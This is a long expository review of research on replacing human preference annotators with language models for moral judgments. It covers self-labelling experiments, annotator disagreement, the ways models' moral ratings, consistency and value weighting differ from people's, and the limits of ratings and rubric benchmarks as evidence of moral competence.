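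Models can also favor model-written text, a bias specific to them. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) found that two Llama models, when ranking summaries, favored their own and also preferred model-written summaries in general to human ones. Further training reduced both biases, and training on human-written text reduced them most. *Anyprefer* (2025) warns that a model that labels its own answers for its own training can amplify its existing biases.

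A model's judgment also comes from people. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) attributes a model's ability to improve without new labels to what it learned in its original training on text. If most of the people who wrote that text shared a moral blind spot, the model may well have it too. The model was trained on far more text than any annotator has read, but more text from the same culture wouldn't necessarily correct that culture's mistakes.

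### Training on human labels and on a model's labels

In 2022, Constitutional AI replaced human labels about harm with a model's labels. A 2023 paper by Lee and co-authors on reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) compared models trained on equal numbers of human and AI labels. Newer studies train on labels that a model produces without human examples, and compare labels at equal cost.

The lead author of the study on misleading answers also led a direct test of whether human labels hold models back. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had models that had been trained only to predict text label data without any human examples. Their method searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others, with as few contradictions as possible:

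```
score = α × (how well each label predicts the others) - (number of contradictions)
```

The weight α balances the two parts. Suppose the model must label four claims as true or false: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, that cheating on a programming test is more harmless than writing correct code, and that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. Opposite claims can't both be true. Of the remaining combinations, the one that favors honesty and correct code scores highest, because it fits the model's existing concept of harmlessness. The search starts with a few random labels, adds or revises one at a time, and usually keeps changes that raise the score.

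They then trained Llama 3.1 70B on different labels for the same pairs of answers and tested how well it identified the more helpful and harmless answer. They counted the majority of four human labels as correct.

| Source of the training labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person per pair | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.2% |
| The model's own coherent labels | 68.0% |

The model scored highest when trained on its own labels, but only by 2.5 percentage points on 933 test pairs. Since the standard was a human majority, the model learned the human consensus slightly better from its own labels than from individual people's labels. Training on GPT-4o's labels worked no better than training on people's. Wen and colleagues suggest that the human labels used to train GPT-4o may limit its ability to judge such answers.

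A further test used a task with known answers, identifying which of two blog posts a man wrote. Five people were right 60% of the time. A model trained on its own labels was right about 80% of the time, almost the same as one trained on the true answers. Human labels can therefore limit what a model learns when people are bad at a task and the model already has the relevant ability. It is harder to establish whether moral judgment is such a task, because there are no true answers to check against.

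They also trained two assistants based on Claude 4 Sonnet. One used a reward model trained on Anthropic's best human labels, and the other used a reward model trained on the model's own labels. The two did equally well on average, but the assistant trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and programming. The scores came from another Anthropic model, a reward model based on Claude 4 Opus, so the higher safety score doesn't show that the assistant's moral judgment was better.

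Banerjee and colleagues compared human and synthetic preference data at equal cost, using three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They estimated that a human-labelled example costs $1.30 and a synthetic one about one cent. Synthetic data matched or beat human data at every budget where they tested both. Most of its benefit came from the first few hundred dollars of data. The gains then levelled off, probably because one small model had written all the answers and another had labelled them.

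On helpfulness, models trained on human data improved more slowly than those trained on synthetic data, but they kept improving. At a budget of $13,000, human data beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models. On summarization, human data never caught up with synthetic data. Mixing the two generally did worse than using the better one alone. Among the human data, labels from annotators with explicit guidelines helped steadily, but preferences inferred from Reddit votes made all three models worse than before training.

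This comparison has two weaknesses. The human and synthetic data contained different questions and answers, so the labels alone may not explain the results. Also, the model that judged the outcome, gpt-oss-20b, may favor the style that models learn from synthetic data. It agreed with two of the paper's authors about as often as they agreed with each other, but that check covered only 50 comparisons per task.

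### Disagreement that is not a mistake

A minority label may not be an error, though this section has treated it as one so far. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates mistakes from cases where more than one answer is acceptable, depending on what a user wants. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) noted that many comparisons have no clear correct answer, so annotators often disagree even when they understand the task in the same way and try to be consistent.

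Selecting annotators carefully doesn't remove such disagreement. *HREF* (2024) recruited graduates with approval ratings above 99% on Prolific, gave 50 of them a qualification test, and hired 16 at $16 an hour. Their average agreement was only 67%.

Annotators disagree partly because they weigh values differently. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference, but 69% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately. Two annotators might agree that Answer A is fairer to the husband and Answer B is kinder to the friend, but choose different answers because one cares more about fairness. Asking about fairness and kindness separately would show that they disagree only about priorities.

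Other disagreements disappear once people talk. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that its researchers agreed with each other about 73% of the time overall, but about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. The discussion may have revealed something a researcher had overlooked, or one researcher may have given way to another. Summaries also raise few questions of value, whereas two people who disagree about loyalty to a friend could talk for hours without agreeing.

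*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* emphasizes a third possibility, that an annotator may have no settled view. Her answer then carries no information about her values or depends on how the researchers framed the question. For example, someone who has never thought about whether outsiders should reveal an affair still has to choose an answer.

The formula for accuracy can't distinguish mistakes from differences in values. Agreement of 72.6% could mean that every annotator is right 84% of the time. It could equally mean that 84% of people prefer one answer, 16% prefer the other, and everyone reports their view without error. If the minority labels are mistakes, taking the majority of five labels helps by reducing the share of wrong labels from 16% to about 3%. If they express a different value, the same procedure removes most traces of a view that about one person in six holds.

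A model's own labels wouldn't restore that view. Wen and colleagues invented a person who likes poems that mention the sun, then had a model label which of two poems was better without mentioning this preference. The model did no better than guessing, because nothing in its general idea of a good poem favored mentions of the sun. A community with unusual views about loyalty would have the same problem. Its members would have to say what they value, and preferably why, since a label doesn't record the reason.

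## Where models' moral judgments depart from people's

A model can please readers and rank above most annotators on moral labelling but still differ from people in important ways. It may rate minor wrongs too harshly, give one side's answer to questions that divide people, or change its answer when someone rewords the question.

Differences between a model's moral judgments and people's aren't always mistakes by the model. If a model recommends telling a husband about his wife's affair under one wording of the question and advises against it under another, at least one of its answers is wrong. But if it gives less weight to loyalty between friends than most people do, either the model or most people could be wrong.

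### More extreme ratings

In earlier work by Dillion's team, GPT-3.5's moral ratings correlated almost perfectly with people's. A study in *Scientific Reports*, led by Ohio State University communication researcher Matthew Grizzard, found that ratings can correlate strongly and still differ greatly. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), his team compared predictions from text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o with 940 people's average ratings of 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. The predictions correlated strongly with the averages but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse.

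A correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. It ignores whether one set is stretched or shifted, as in this invented example with a scale from -5 (very wrong) to 5 (very good):

| Act | People's average | Model's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Robbing a man at gunpoint | -3 | -4 |
| Shouting at a waiter | -2 | -2.5 |
| Buying a computer | 0 | 0.5 |
| Returning a lost wallet | 2 | 3.5 |

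Each of the model's ratings is 1.5 times people's average plus 0.5, so the correlation is a perfect 1 even though every rating is off. A high correlation is also easier to get when the cases vary widely. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* notes that the scenarios Dillion's team used ranged from yelling at a server to harming another person. A model could therefore do well largely by separating serious wrongs from trivial ones.

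Stretched ratings don't harm preference labels, because the better of two answers still scores higher, but they matter if a developer sets a cutoff. If a platform flagged every act rated below -2.2, it would flag shouting at a waiter if it used the model's rating in the example, but not if it used people's average rating.

Grizzard's team also found that one model used only nine different scores for all 60 situations and the other used 16, while people's average ratings took 57 different values. When a model gives two very different acts the same score, the scores don't show which is worse. But averages of many people's ratings are nearly always different from one another, and a single person rating 60 situations might also use only a few scores. A fairer test would compare the models with individual people.

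The models' harsher ratings of bad acts might be more accurate in some cases. If a quarter of raters click at random, an act that careful raters score at -4 will average about -3, and a model that rates it -4 will look too extreme. But random clicking would not explain why the models also rated neutral acts too favorably. Grizzard's participants may also have been careful.

*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) found a larger difference. Models rated how fair, just, accurate and intelligent a fictional "Person X" was in cases about different professions. In the construction worker case, people's median rating in a 2019 study was 4, the neutral midpoint of a 1-to-7 scale. Claude's ratings were mostly close to 1. GPT-4o's varied more but stayed below the midpoint.

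### Less weight on loyalty, authority and sanctity

Models also differ from people in how serious they consider different kinds of wrong. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models from several companies with average human ratings published in 2015. The models ranked the kinds of wrong in roughly the same order as people did, but on average they rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as more serious and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less serious. The largest difference was on loyalty violations, which OpenAI's models rated especially low.

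This difference could change a model's verdict on the affair. The reasons for telling the husband are largely about fairness to him, while loyalty to the friend is the main reason to stay silent. A model that gives loyalty less weight will more often recommend telling him, even if it identifies every consideration that a person would.

Whether that is an improvement depends on one's moral views. Someone who thinks loyalty mostly helps people cover up wrongdoing would welcome it, while someone who thinks friendship creates real duties would consider it a flaw. The paper notes that the pattern resembles the views of political liberals, so it is more likely that the models absorbed one group's values in training than that they worked out something most people had missed, although that group could still be right.

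Models can be wrong about what people in other cultures value. This is a question of fact, so it is easier to check than whether a moral judgment is right. Aliah Zewail, who studied how models represent moral values across nations, told UMass Amherst that the models portray less Western countries as less morally concerned than they are.

### Questions that divide people

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, tested whether models reproduce the spread of human opinion. They collected posts from r/AmITheAsshole, the forum that Cheng and colleagues used to study sycophancy. GPT-4o-mini retold each post, and the researchers kept only the retellings that it no longer recognized as coming from the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas with an average of 32 human verdicts each. They asked ten models for a verdict and a reason, repeating each question as many times as there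 were human verdicts, and calculated

```
gap = |share of people who say "acceptable" - share of the model's answers that say "acceptable"|
```

The average gap was 0.25 for the best models, which included OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini, and 0.28 for the Claude models. The gap was small on questions where nearly everyone agreed, but rose to 0.34 for OpenAI's models where people were almost evenly split. On those questions, even the best models often gave the same verdict nearly every time, usually "acceptable".

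Some of this is arithmetic. If 55% of people say it is acceptable to keep quiet about an affair and a model always answers "acceptable", the gap is 0.45. If 95% of people say it is acceptable, the gap is only 0.05. Any judge with a settled view would show this pattern, however wise, and so would one person who answered the question 32 times. Chance also adds to the gap. When opinion is evenly split, two groups of 32 people drawn at random from the same population will differ by about 0.10 on average.

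The models and the people also read different texts. The forum's users judged the original posts, while the models judged GPT-4o-mini's retellings, which may have left out a detail that could easily change the verdict in a close case.

The gap is therefore weak evidence that models judge badly. But a developer who uses a model's labels to learn what people think could record silence about the affair as acceptable without learning that 45% of people disagree. A human majority label would also omit this disagreement.

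A model's settled answer isn't always the most popular one among people. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* discusses a three-option trolley problem that researchers had earlier given to bilingual students. Of the students, 39.2% would do nothing, 34% would flip the switch, and 26.9% would push a man into the trolley's path. ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet both chose to flip the switch, a defensible compromise that about two-thirds of the students did not choose.

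Russo and colleagues also sorted the reasons that people and models gave into 60 values. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of those in the models' reasons but 35.2% of those in people's. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the values in the models' reasons and 5.5% in people's. Nine of the ten most common values were the same for both, so the models mostly cited the values that people cite most often.

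Here too, the researchers compared many people with repeated answers from a few models. Within a single dilemma, the difference was much smaller. On a measure of variety where 0 means every reason appeals to the same value, people scored 0.57 and the models 0.46.

A wider range of values isn't necessarily better. People mentioned child welfare more often than the models did, and advice about an affair would be worse if it overlooked the couple's children. But people also mentioned convenience more often, and convenience seldom settles a moral question. The models could use a wider range when prompted. When Russo and colleagues gave them values that people tend to mention on similar topics, their match with people improved by 64.3%.

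### The same verdict for different reasons

A model and a person can also agree on a verdict for different reasons, and then disagree on a slightly different case. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 500 short items from ETHICS, a widely used collection of moral test questions. Three people from a pool of five labelled each item. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the human majority on 88–89% of items, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. On 300 of the items, the people and models also chose their reasons from a fixed list.

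In one item, someone asks a driver whether he is supposed to pay cash at the toll booth, and he says no, because he stole the car. All the annotators and models rejected this excuse. Two of the three annotators marked it as irrelevant, presumably because stealing a car doesn't cancel the toll. All the models marked it as morally wrong, which is true of the theft but doesn't explain why the excuse fails.

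On the items about excuses, the annotators' most common reason was that the excuse was irrelevant (37.9%), while the three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time. Several models even applied that label to someone who said he didn't need to walk the dog because he had walked it yesterday. The annotators seem clearly right here, since the excuse is poor but hardly immoral. However, the models may have misunderstood the categories rather than the situations.

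The models also cited promise-keeping much less often than the annotators, who chose it more than any other principle when they judged excuses in moral terms. Suppose the user had promised her friend to keep the affair secret. A model that rarely accounts for promises might recommend telling the husband without factoring in that promise. It could still agree with annotators on every case that didn't involve a promise, so a developer who checked only those cases would miss the problem.

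In another item, the models' judgment was arguably better. A seller claims that he deserves good publicity from a customer because he sold the customer a nice truck. All three annotators found this reasonable, but the leading models did not. The customer has already paid for the truck, so it is at least doubtful that he owes the seller any publicity.

The annotators' reasons also differed from each other's. Machidon and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the number of principles that two judges both chose by the number that either chose. On everyday wrongs, the overlap averaged 0.42 between two annotators, 0.35 between an annotator and a model, and 0.69 between two of the leading models. A model's reasons matched an annotator's only slightly less well than another annotator's did. Because the leading models' reasons were more alike than the annotators' were, replacing several annotators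 with several models would probably reduce the variety of reasons behind the labels.

These figures depend on only five annotators, all from a broadly Central European background. The researchers also warn that a model's stated reasons may not have produced its verdict.

### Answers that change with the wording

Kazuhiro Takemoto had models decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare, and reported that their choices largely matched people's. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) repeated the experiment and found that changing the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" often reversed a model's preferences.

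Oh and Demberg also found that the original experiment hadn't distributed features such as age evenly between the two labels. If young people die more often in Case 2, a model that tends to pick Case 1 will appear to favor the young. When they balanced the cases, some models chose at random on several features. They tested models including GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and small Llama models, all of which are now old.

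This sensitivity to wording is a fault, because no moral theory makes a pedestrian's claim to life depend on whether the question calls her option 1 or option A. It appeared mainly in dilemmas. When no values conflicted, the models answered accurately under all the wordings.

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared how consistently models and people answer moral questions. As Dolan (2025) explains in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the researchers gave realistic dilemmas to GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, and to samples of people. They varied the wording so that the same course of action sometimes required the answer "yes" and sometimes "no". In a dilemma about revealing an affair, the two versions might be "Should I tell her husband?" and "Should I keep it from her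 husband?" Answering "no" to both is a contradiction. Most of the models leaned towards "no" under either wording, while people's answers stayed relatively stable.

The models also favored inaction more strongly than people did. This is harder to call a mistake, because an adviser who has heard only one side of a story has reason to be cautious, and telling the husband can't be undone. But the models favored inaction even when acting would have helped more people. They were also more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. Many moral views would count that as an improvement, though an adviser gives up nothing by recommending that someone else make a sacrifice.

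*LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* suggests judging a bias by how well it works in practice, since many human shortcuts serve people well. When the consequences can be measured, that is a sensible test for a bias such as favoring inaction. It helps less with the affair, because people who knew all the consequences could still disagree about whether the user should have spoken up.

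Cheung and colleagues' experiments also bear on whether human feedback limits models. They compared versions of Llama 3.1 and found both biases in the version trained to be a chatbot, but not in the version trained only to predict text. Maier told Dolan that asking people how good a model's answers are is not enough to catch such biases. An annotator who sees a sensible "no" cannot know that the model would also have said "no" to the opposite question. The blind ratings of moral advice would have missed this for the same reason. But chatbot training involves more than human preference labels, so it is unclear which part caused the biases.

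*The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* (2026) gives a more favorable interpretation. It describes a model's answers with the formula

```
P = 1 / (1 + e^-((θ ± m) / s))
```

Here θ can be read as how far the model leans towards one side of the dilemma, m is how strongly the framing pushes its answer, and s controls how sharply its answers respond to the two. Suppose s = 1 and m = 1. If the model leans only slightly towards telling the husband (θ = 0.5), it recommends telling him 82% of the time under one framing and 38% under the other, so the framing reverses its usual answer. If it leans strongly towards returning a lost wallet (θ = 4), the framing makes little difference, and it recommends returning the wallet 99% of the time under one framing and 95% under the other.

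On this account, rewording a question hides the model's moral judgment but doesn't change it. The paper therefore recommends asking the model the question in every form. A developer labelling data could easily follow this advice by asking a model about each pair of answers in both orders and sending the pairs with conflicting verdicts to a panel of people.

### Choices that do not form a ranking

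A model's answers might also be inconsistent across several questions. Suppose it rates breaking a promise as worse than insulting a parent, insulting a parent as worse than lying, and lying as worse than breaking a promise. Each answer is defensible, but no ranking of the three wrongs fits all of them. Answers that fit a ranking are called transitive.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested five models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast. They used one-sentence descriptions of seven kinds of wrong, such as physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty. For each of the 21 possible pairs, they measured the probability that the model would call one wrong worse than the other. They repeated this at six levels of severity and in two orders of presentation, which gave 12 sets of choices per model, or 60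 in total.

In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's more probable choices formed a ranking. Only eight sets passed a stricter test, which also required the model to give its preferred choice at least 90% probability in every pair. GPT-5.2 did best, with rankings in 10 of its 12 sets, six of which passed the stricter test.

Wasson and colleagues describe this structure as partial and unstable, but it is far from random. There are 2²¹ ways to choose between the members of 21 pairs, and only 7! of them form a ranking:

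```
7! / 2^21 = 5,040 / 2,097,152 ≈ 0.24%
```

Coin flips would therefore pass the first test about once in 400 attempts. But a model that always picked whichever wrong came first could also pass if the wrongs always appeared in the same order.

Reversing the order of presentation helps distinguish a ranking of values from a habit of this kind. In 26 of the 30 comparisons, the ranking changed, or the model's choices violated transitivity in a different way. This standard is strict, because swapping two neighbouring wrongs counts as a change, but some changes were large. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm fell from the worst of the seven wrongs to the second least bad.

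Averaging a model's answers over the 12 sets hid these problems. Four of the five models then appeared to have a clear ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad, which is how most people rank them. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, this average ranking did not match the ranking from any individual set. If a model calls harm worse than disloyalty with 95% probability in one order and 35% in the other, the 65% average looks like a mild, steady preference, which the model showed in neither order.

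Wasson and colleagues cite evidence that people's moral choices are usually transitive, but also that the order and wording of questions can change people's judgments. They say it is unsettled whether these effects are larger in models. Cheung and colleagues found that wording affected models more than people, but they tested older models on different dilemmas.

The transitivity test also required the models to answer immediately. Models that reason before answering might be more consistent.

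### Trolley verdicts from GPT-4o and o1-mini

OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, reasons before it answers. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) compared it with GPT-4o on the switch and bridge versions of the trolley problem. They asked each model 1,000 times whether to pull the lever and 1,000 times whether to push the man off the footbridge. Each time, they asked for a yes or no and the number of people who would die.

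| Question | Answer | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull the lever? | Yes | 41.5% | 99.2% |
| | No | 30.7% | 0.0% |
| | Evaded or refused | 27.8% | 0.8% |
| Push the man? | Yes | 0.0% | 40.1% |
| | No | 89.0% | 19.4% |
| | Evaded or refused | 11.0% | 40.5% |

At these rates, someone who asked GPT-4o about the lever twice would get a yes and a no about a quarter of the time. This inconsistency is a serious fault in an adviser, since contradictory advice from an earlier ChatGPT changed readers' verdicts. Pfeffer and colleagues say that GPT-4o's mix of answers about the lever resembles human survey results, but survey answers vary because different people hold different views, whereas here one model gave different answers to the same question.

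In the lever version of the trolley problem, o1-mini was almost perfectly consistent and agreed with most people. In the footbridge version, it was less consistent and usually disagreed with them. When it gave a yes or no answer, it favored pushing by about two to one.

Philosophers disagree about whether this would be progress. Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher, has linked deliberation to utilitarian verdicts, which aim to minimize overall harm, and emotion to verdicts that defend individual rights. If deliberation is the better guide, a model that reasons more and endorses pushing the man may be judging better than most people. The philosopher Frances Kamm replies that more activity in the emotional parts of the brain doesn't make a judgment worse. On her view, o1-mini's extra reasoning isn't evidence that its verdict is right.

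The experiment used only two models and one prompt per problem, so it can't show that more capable models are generally more utilitarian. Asking for the number of deaths may also have made the models more likely to count lives, and it may have affected o1-mini more than the other model.

Older models departed from people in the opposite direction. *The Moral Turing Test* (2024), the preprint of the study by Garcia and colleagues, reported that GPT-3.5 models were more sensitive than people to whether the agent does the harm personally. A developer that labels its data with each new model could therefore change the moral judgments in that data without intending to.

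## What ratings and agreement scores can show about moral judgment

The case for replacing annotators with models usually begins with ratings and ends with training data. It makes four claims, each of which is supposed to support the next:

1. Readers rate a model's moral answers at least as highly as people's.
2. The model's answers are therefore at least as good.
3. The model therefore judges moral questions at least as well as those people do.
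4. Its labels would therefore be at least as good for training as theirs.

The blind ratings support the first claim for a few OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024. Any further conclusion requires assumptions about the raters, the cases and the labels, and the ratings can't confirm those assumptions.

### Do higher ratings mean better answers?

In the pilot study by Meincke and colleagues, raters chose GPT-4's advice over Appiah's 57% of the time. Suppose that one piece of advice in each pair really was better. The share of choices that went to GPT-4 then depends on how often its advice was better and on how well raters recognize better advice:

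```
share choosing GPT-4 = b × m + (1 - b) × (1 - h)
```

Here b is the share of pairs in which GPT-4's advice is better, m is the chance that a rater picks GPT-4's advice when it is better, and h is the chance that she picks Appiah's when his is better. Very different combinations produce the same 57%:

| Raters recognize GPT-4's better advice (m) | Raters recognize Appiah's better advice (h) | GPT-4's advice is really better (b) |
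|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 67.5% of pairs |
| 60% | 60% | 85% of pairs |
| 90% | 65% | 40% of pairs |

Where m and h are equal, raters make mistakes but don't favor either side. Their mistakes pull the result towards 50%, which hides part of GPT-4's lead. So the kind of carelessness that worried Marcus damages the ratings less than it seems, if it is random. In the bottom row, raters are right more often overall, but they like how GPT-4 writes and often choose it when Appiah's advice is better. GPT-4 therefore wins the ratings even though Appiah gives better advice in most pairs.

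Style or a preference for the majority's verdict could cause such a lean. To measure the lean, researchers would need to know which advice was better, which is what they were supposed to learn from the ratings.

### Do better answers mean better judgment?

A good answer doesn't always come from good judgment. Kilov and colleagues illustrate this with mathematics in *Discerning What Matters*. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematical questions would repeat their common errors, such as the belief that multiplying always makes a number larger, so people would agree with it even though it was bad at mathematics.

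How well a model seems to judge can also depend on which cases researchers choose. The study's coefficients imply that raters preferred Claude 3.7 Sonnet's account of what mattered morally to a layperson's about 53% of the time on cases from published collections, but only 41% of the time on new cases full of irrelevant detail. The published cases may have been in Claude's training data, and a developer's data is more likely to resemble the new cases.

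The claim about training data needs still more evidence, because a model that labels preferences only chooses between answers. The best evidence on this point comes from the experiment in which Wen and colleagues trained a model on its own labels, rather than from ratings of advice. But that experiment still used the judgment of a human majority as the answer key.

### Raters from the same crowd as the annotators

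Crowdworkers supplied most of the blind ratings. If their labels are weak evidence of which moral answer is right, their preference for GPT-4 in those ratings is weak evidence too.

For each of its two experiments, *Discerning What Matters* recruited 22 Prolific users to write answers and nearly 600 others to compare those answers with the models'. In the first experiment, an average of 72% of raters sided with the majority on each comparison. About 12 people judged each comparison, and if they had all guessed at random, the larger side would still have averaged about 61%. The raters therefore shared some standard, but only loosely.

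It is unclear whether the standard was good. In the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues added answers from professional moral philosophers, and raters did not significantly prefer them to the laypeople's on any of the five aspects of moral competence. The researchers take this as a sign that the laypeople reasoned about as well as the philosophers. That could be true, especially since the researchers had picked the best lay answer to each case from a slightly larger pool. But the result would be the same if the raters couldn't recognize good moral reasoning. In that case, their preference for GPT-4o over laypeople on the published cases would be only weak evidence that it reasoned better.

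Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* describes current models as probably better at moral reasoning than the median human, and suggests that readers see for themselves by giving a capable model any moral problem they like. A reader who does this becomes another rater, and how much she can learn from the model's answer depends on how good her own moral judgment is.

Some raters may be giving a model's opinion instead of their own. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that between 30% and 90% of crowdsourced survey responses may be compromised, a range so wide that the true share is largely unknown.

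### Comparing answers and pooling ratings

A defender of the ratings could reply that raters don't need to be good moral thinkers, because recognizing a good answer is easier than writing one. Someone who wouldn't have thought of giving the friend two weeks to confess her affair may see at once that it is sensible.

This is plausible, but there seems to be no direct test of it on moral questions. Zhu and Lazar's checklist experiment provides some indirect evidence. Checklists by four small models covered 81–86% of the content of the philosophers' lists, but the same models' own answers to the dilemmas scored only 54–58%. So these models were better at listing what a good answer should include than at writing one. However, a list has room for every consideration, while an answer has to select and weigh them. Knowing what an answer should mention is also different from knowing which of two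 answers is better when both mention it.

People seem to judge moral answers fairly reliably when the question is narrow. In *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), two experts independently decided whether models' answers met particular criteria. Their agreement was 0.75, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Omar and colleagues examined labels for which of two answers people preferred overall, where agreement was only 0.28 on a similar scale. The two studies involved different people and material, so narrower questions may not explain the whole gap.

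Pooling judgments offers another defense, because it cancels random errors. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (Schuster and Kilov, 2025) discusses the Condorcet jury theorem, which formalizes this point. If 301 raters are each right 55% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 96% of the time. But if a shared bias lowers each rater's accuracy to 45%, the majority is right only about 4% of the time.

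Schuster and Kilov accept that pooled judgments work well for tasks such as recognizing faces. Crowdworkers can label clear photographs correctly, and a system trained on the labeled photographs can identify the same people in photographs too blurry for anyone to recognize them. They argue that this success doesn't extend to controversial moral questions. One reason to agree is that a clearer account of an affair wouldn't settle whether to tell the husband, the way a clear photograph settles who is in a blurry one.

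Both replies also strengthen the case for human annotators, because people who supply preference labels also compare finished answers, and developers can pool their labels. Anyone who trusts several hundred Prolific users to recognize that GPT-4's advice is better should also trust a large group of them to label training data. On that view, the ratings are evidence against relying on one hurried annotator but give little reason to doubt a panel.

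The defender can also cite ethics scholars and clergy, whose results were similar to laypeople's. But only 11 of them compared GPT-4's advice with Appiah's, which is too few to show much. A larger panel would strengthen this evidence only if people trained in ethics judge moral questions better than others do.

### Recognizing a moral expert

In a passage from "Moral Experts" (1972) that Schuster and Kilov quote, the philosopher Peter Singer argues that someone who knows moral concepts and arguments, and has ample time to gather information and think, "may reasonably be expected to reach a soundly based conclusion more often" than someone without these advantages. By this standard, a model has a better claim to expertise than a hurried crowdworker, because it has processed more moral philosophy than anyone could read and has no financial reason to rush. But Singer was describing people, who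 can usually apply the arguments they know. A model that can recite every argument about a moral question may still reverse its verdict when someone rewords the question.

Even if moral experts exist, other people may not be able to identify them, a difficulty Michael Cholbi discussed in 2007 as the credentials problem. Someone who needs advice about the affair doesn't know the right answer, so she can't tell from the advice alone whether the adviser is an expert.

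In medicine, outsiders have other ways to check who is right. Schuster and Kilov note that a biopsy can settle a disagreement between two dermatologists about whether a mole is cancerous, and the profession's standards of care might settle one about treatment. Citing the philosopher Sarah McGrath, they argue that moral disagreements often can't be resolved in either way. They also describe MedEthEx, an early AI system that learned from a medical ethicist's verdicts on cases such as a patient refusing treatment. It needed one definite verdict per case, so when ethicists disagreed, whoever trained it had to decide whose judgment to copy.

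Philosophical training doesn't seem to prevent some simple errors. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order in which professional philosophers considered moral dilemmas influenced their verdicts much as it influenced other people's. This weakens the case for treating philosophers' verdicts as the correct ones, though philosophers who are swayed by order could still notice considerations that most people miss.

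The problem of identifying moral experts by their credentials is less serious for a developer, who only needs to know whether a model judges better than the annotators she would otherwise hire. A layperson can spot some signs of bad judgment, such as an adviser contradicting himself or overlooking someone affected by the decision. If a model shows fewer of these faults than annotators do, that is some evidence that it judges better, even if nobody knows the answers to the hard cases. This evidence can't show which judges better when both avoid the obvious faults and still disagree.

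### Matching style and writing criteria in advance

Kilov and colleagues suggest removing the doubt about style by having models rephrase the human answers, or people rephrase the models' answers, so that both read alike. Someone would have to check that the rephrased answers add no considerations. For example, when GPT-5 freely edited Reddit comments for Kumar and colleagues, it may have added advice as well as changed the wording.

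Experts could also write down what a good answer needs before they see any answers, so that fluent prose can't influence the standard. Chiu and colleagues recruited 53 people with doctorates or professional experience in moral philosophy, who did this for 1,000 dilemmas and wrote 23,018 criteria. Each criterion has a weight from -3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important), and a second expert reviewed each list. For the affair, an expert might give +3 for considering the husband's interests, +2 for suggesting that the user speak to her friend first, and -3 for advising her to search the friend's phone. An answer that meets every positive criterion and no negative one scores 100, and an answer that does the reverse scores 0.

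This method gives credit for good reasons even when experts disagree about the verdict. To check that the criteria didn't favor one side, the researchers had experts write strong arguments for opposite conclusions on 30 of the dilemmas. The two sets of arguments received nearly equal average scores, 0.53 and 0.55, though 30 dilemmas are too few to rule out a small bias. Scoring against a majority label would have counted one side as wrong on every dilemma.

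Long answers meet more criteria simply because they say more, so Chiu and colleagues also report a corrected score:

```
corrected score = average score × 1,000 / average length in characters
```

A model that averaged 80 points with answers of 2,000 characters would drop to 40. This makes it hard to score well by rambling, but it also penalizes answers that are long because the problem is complicated.

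The researchers tested 14 models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and mainly scored the reasoning the models produced before answering. The models did best at avoiding harmful recommendations and worst at weighing considerations against each other. On weighing considerations, they met about 48% of the criteria according to the paper's table, though its text gives 41.5%.

The models' scores had no clear relationship with their rankings on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the answer they prefer. This is only weak evidence against treating popularity as a sign of moral reasoning. Fourteen models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, the site's users ask about many subjects besides morality, and they don't normally see the reasoning that the researchers scored.

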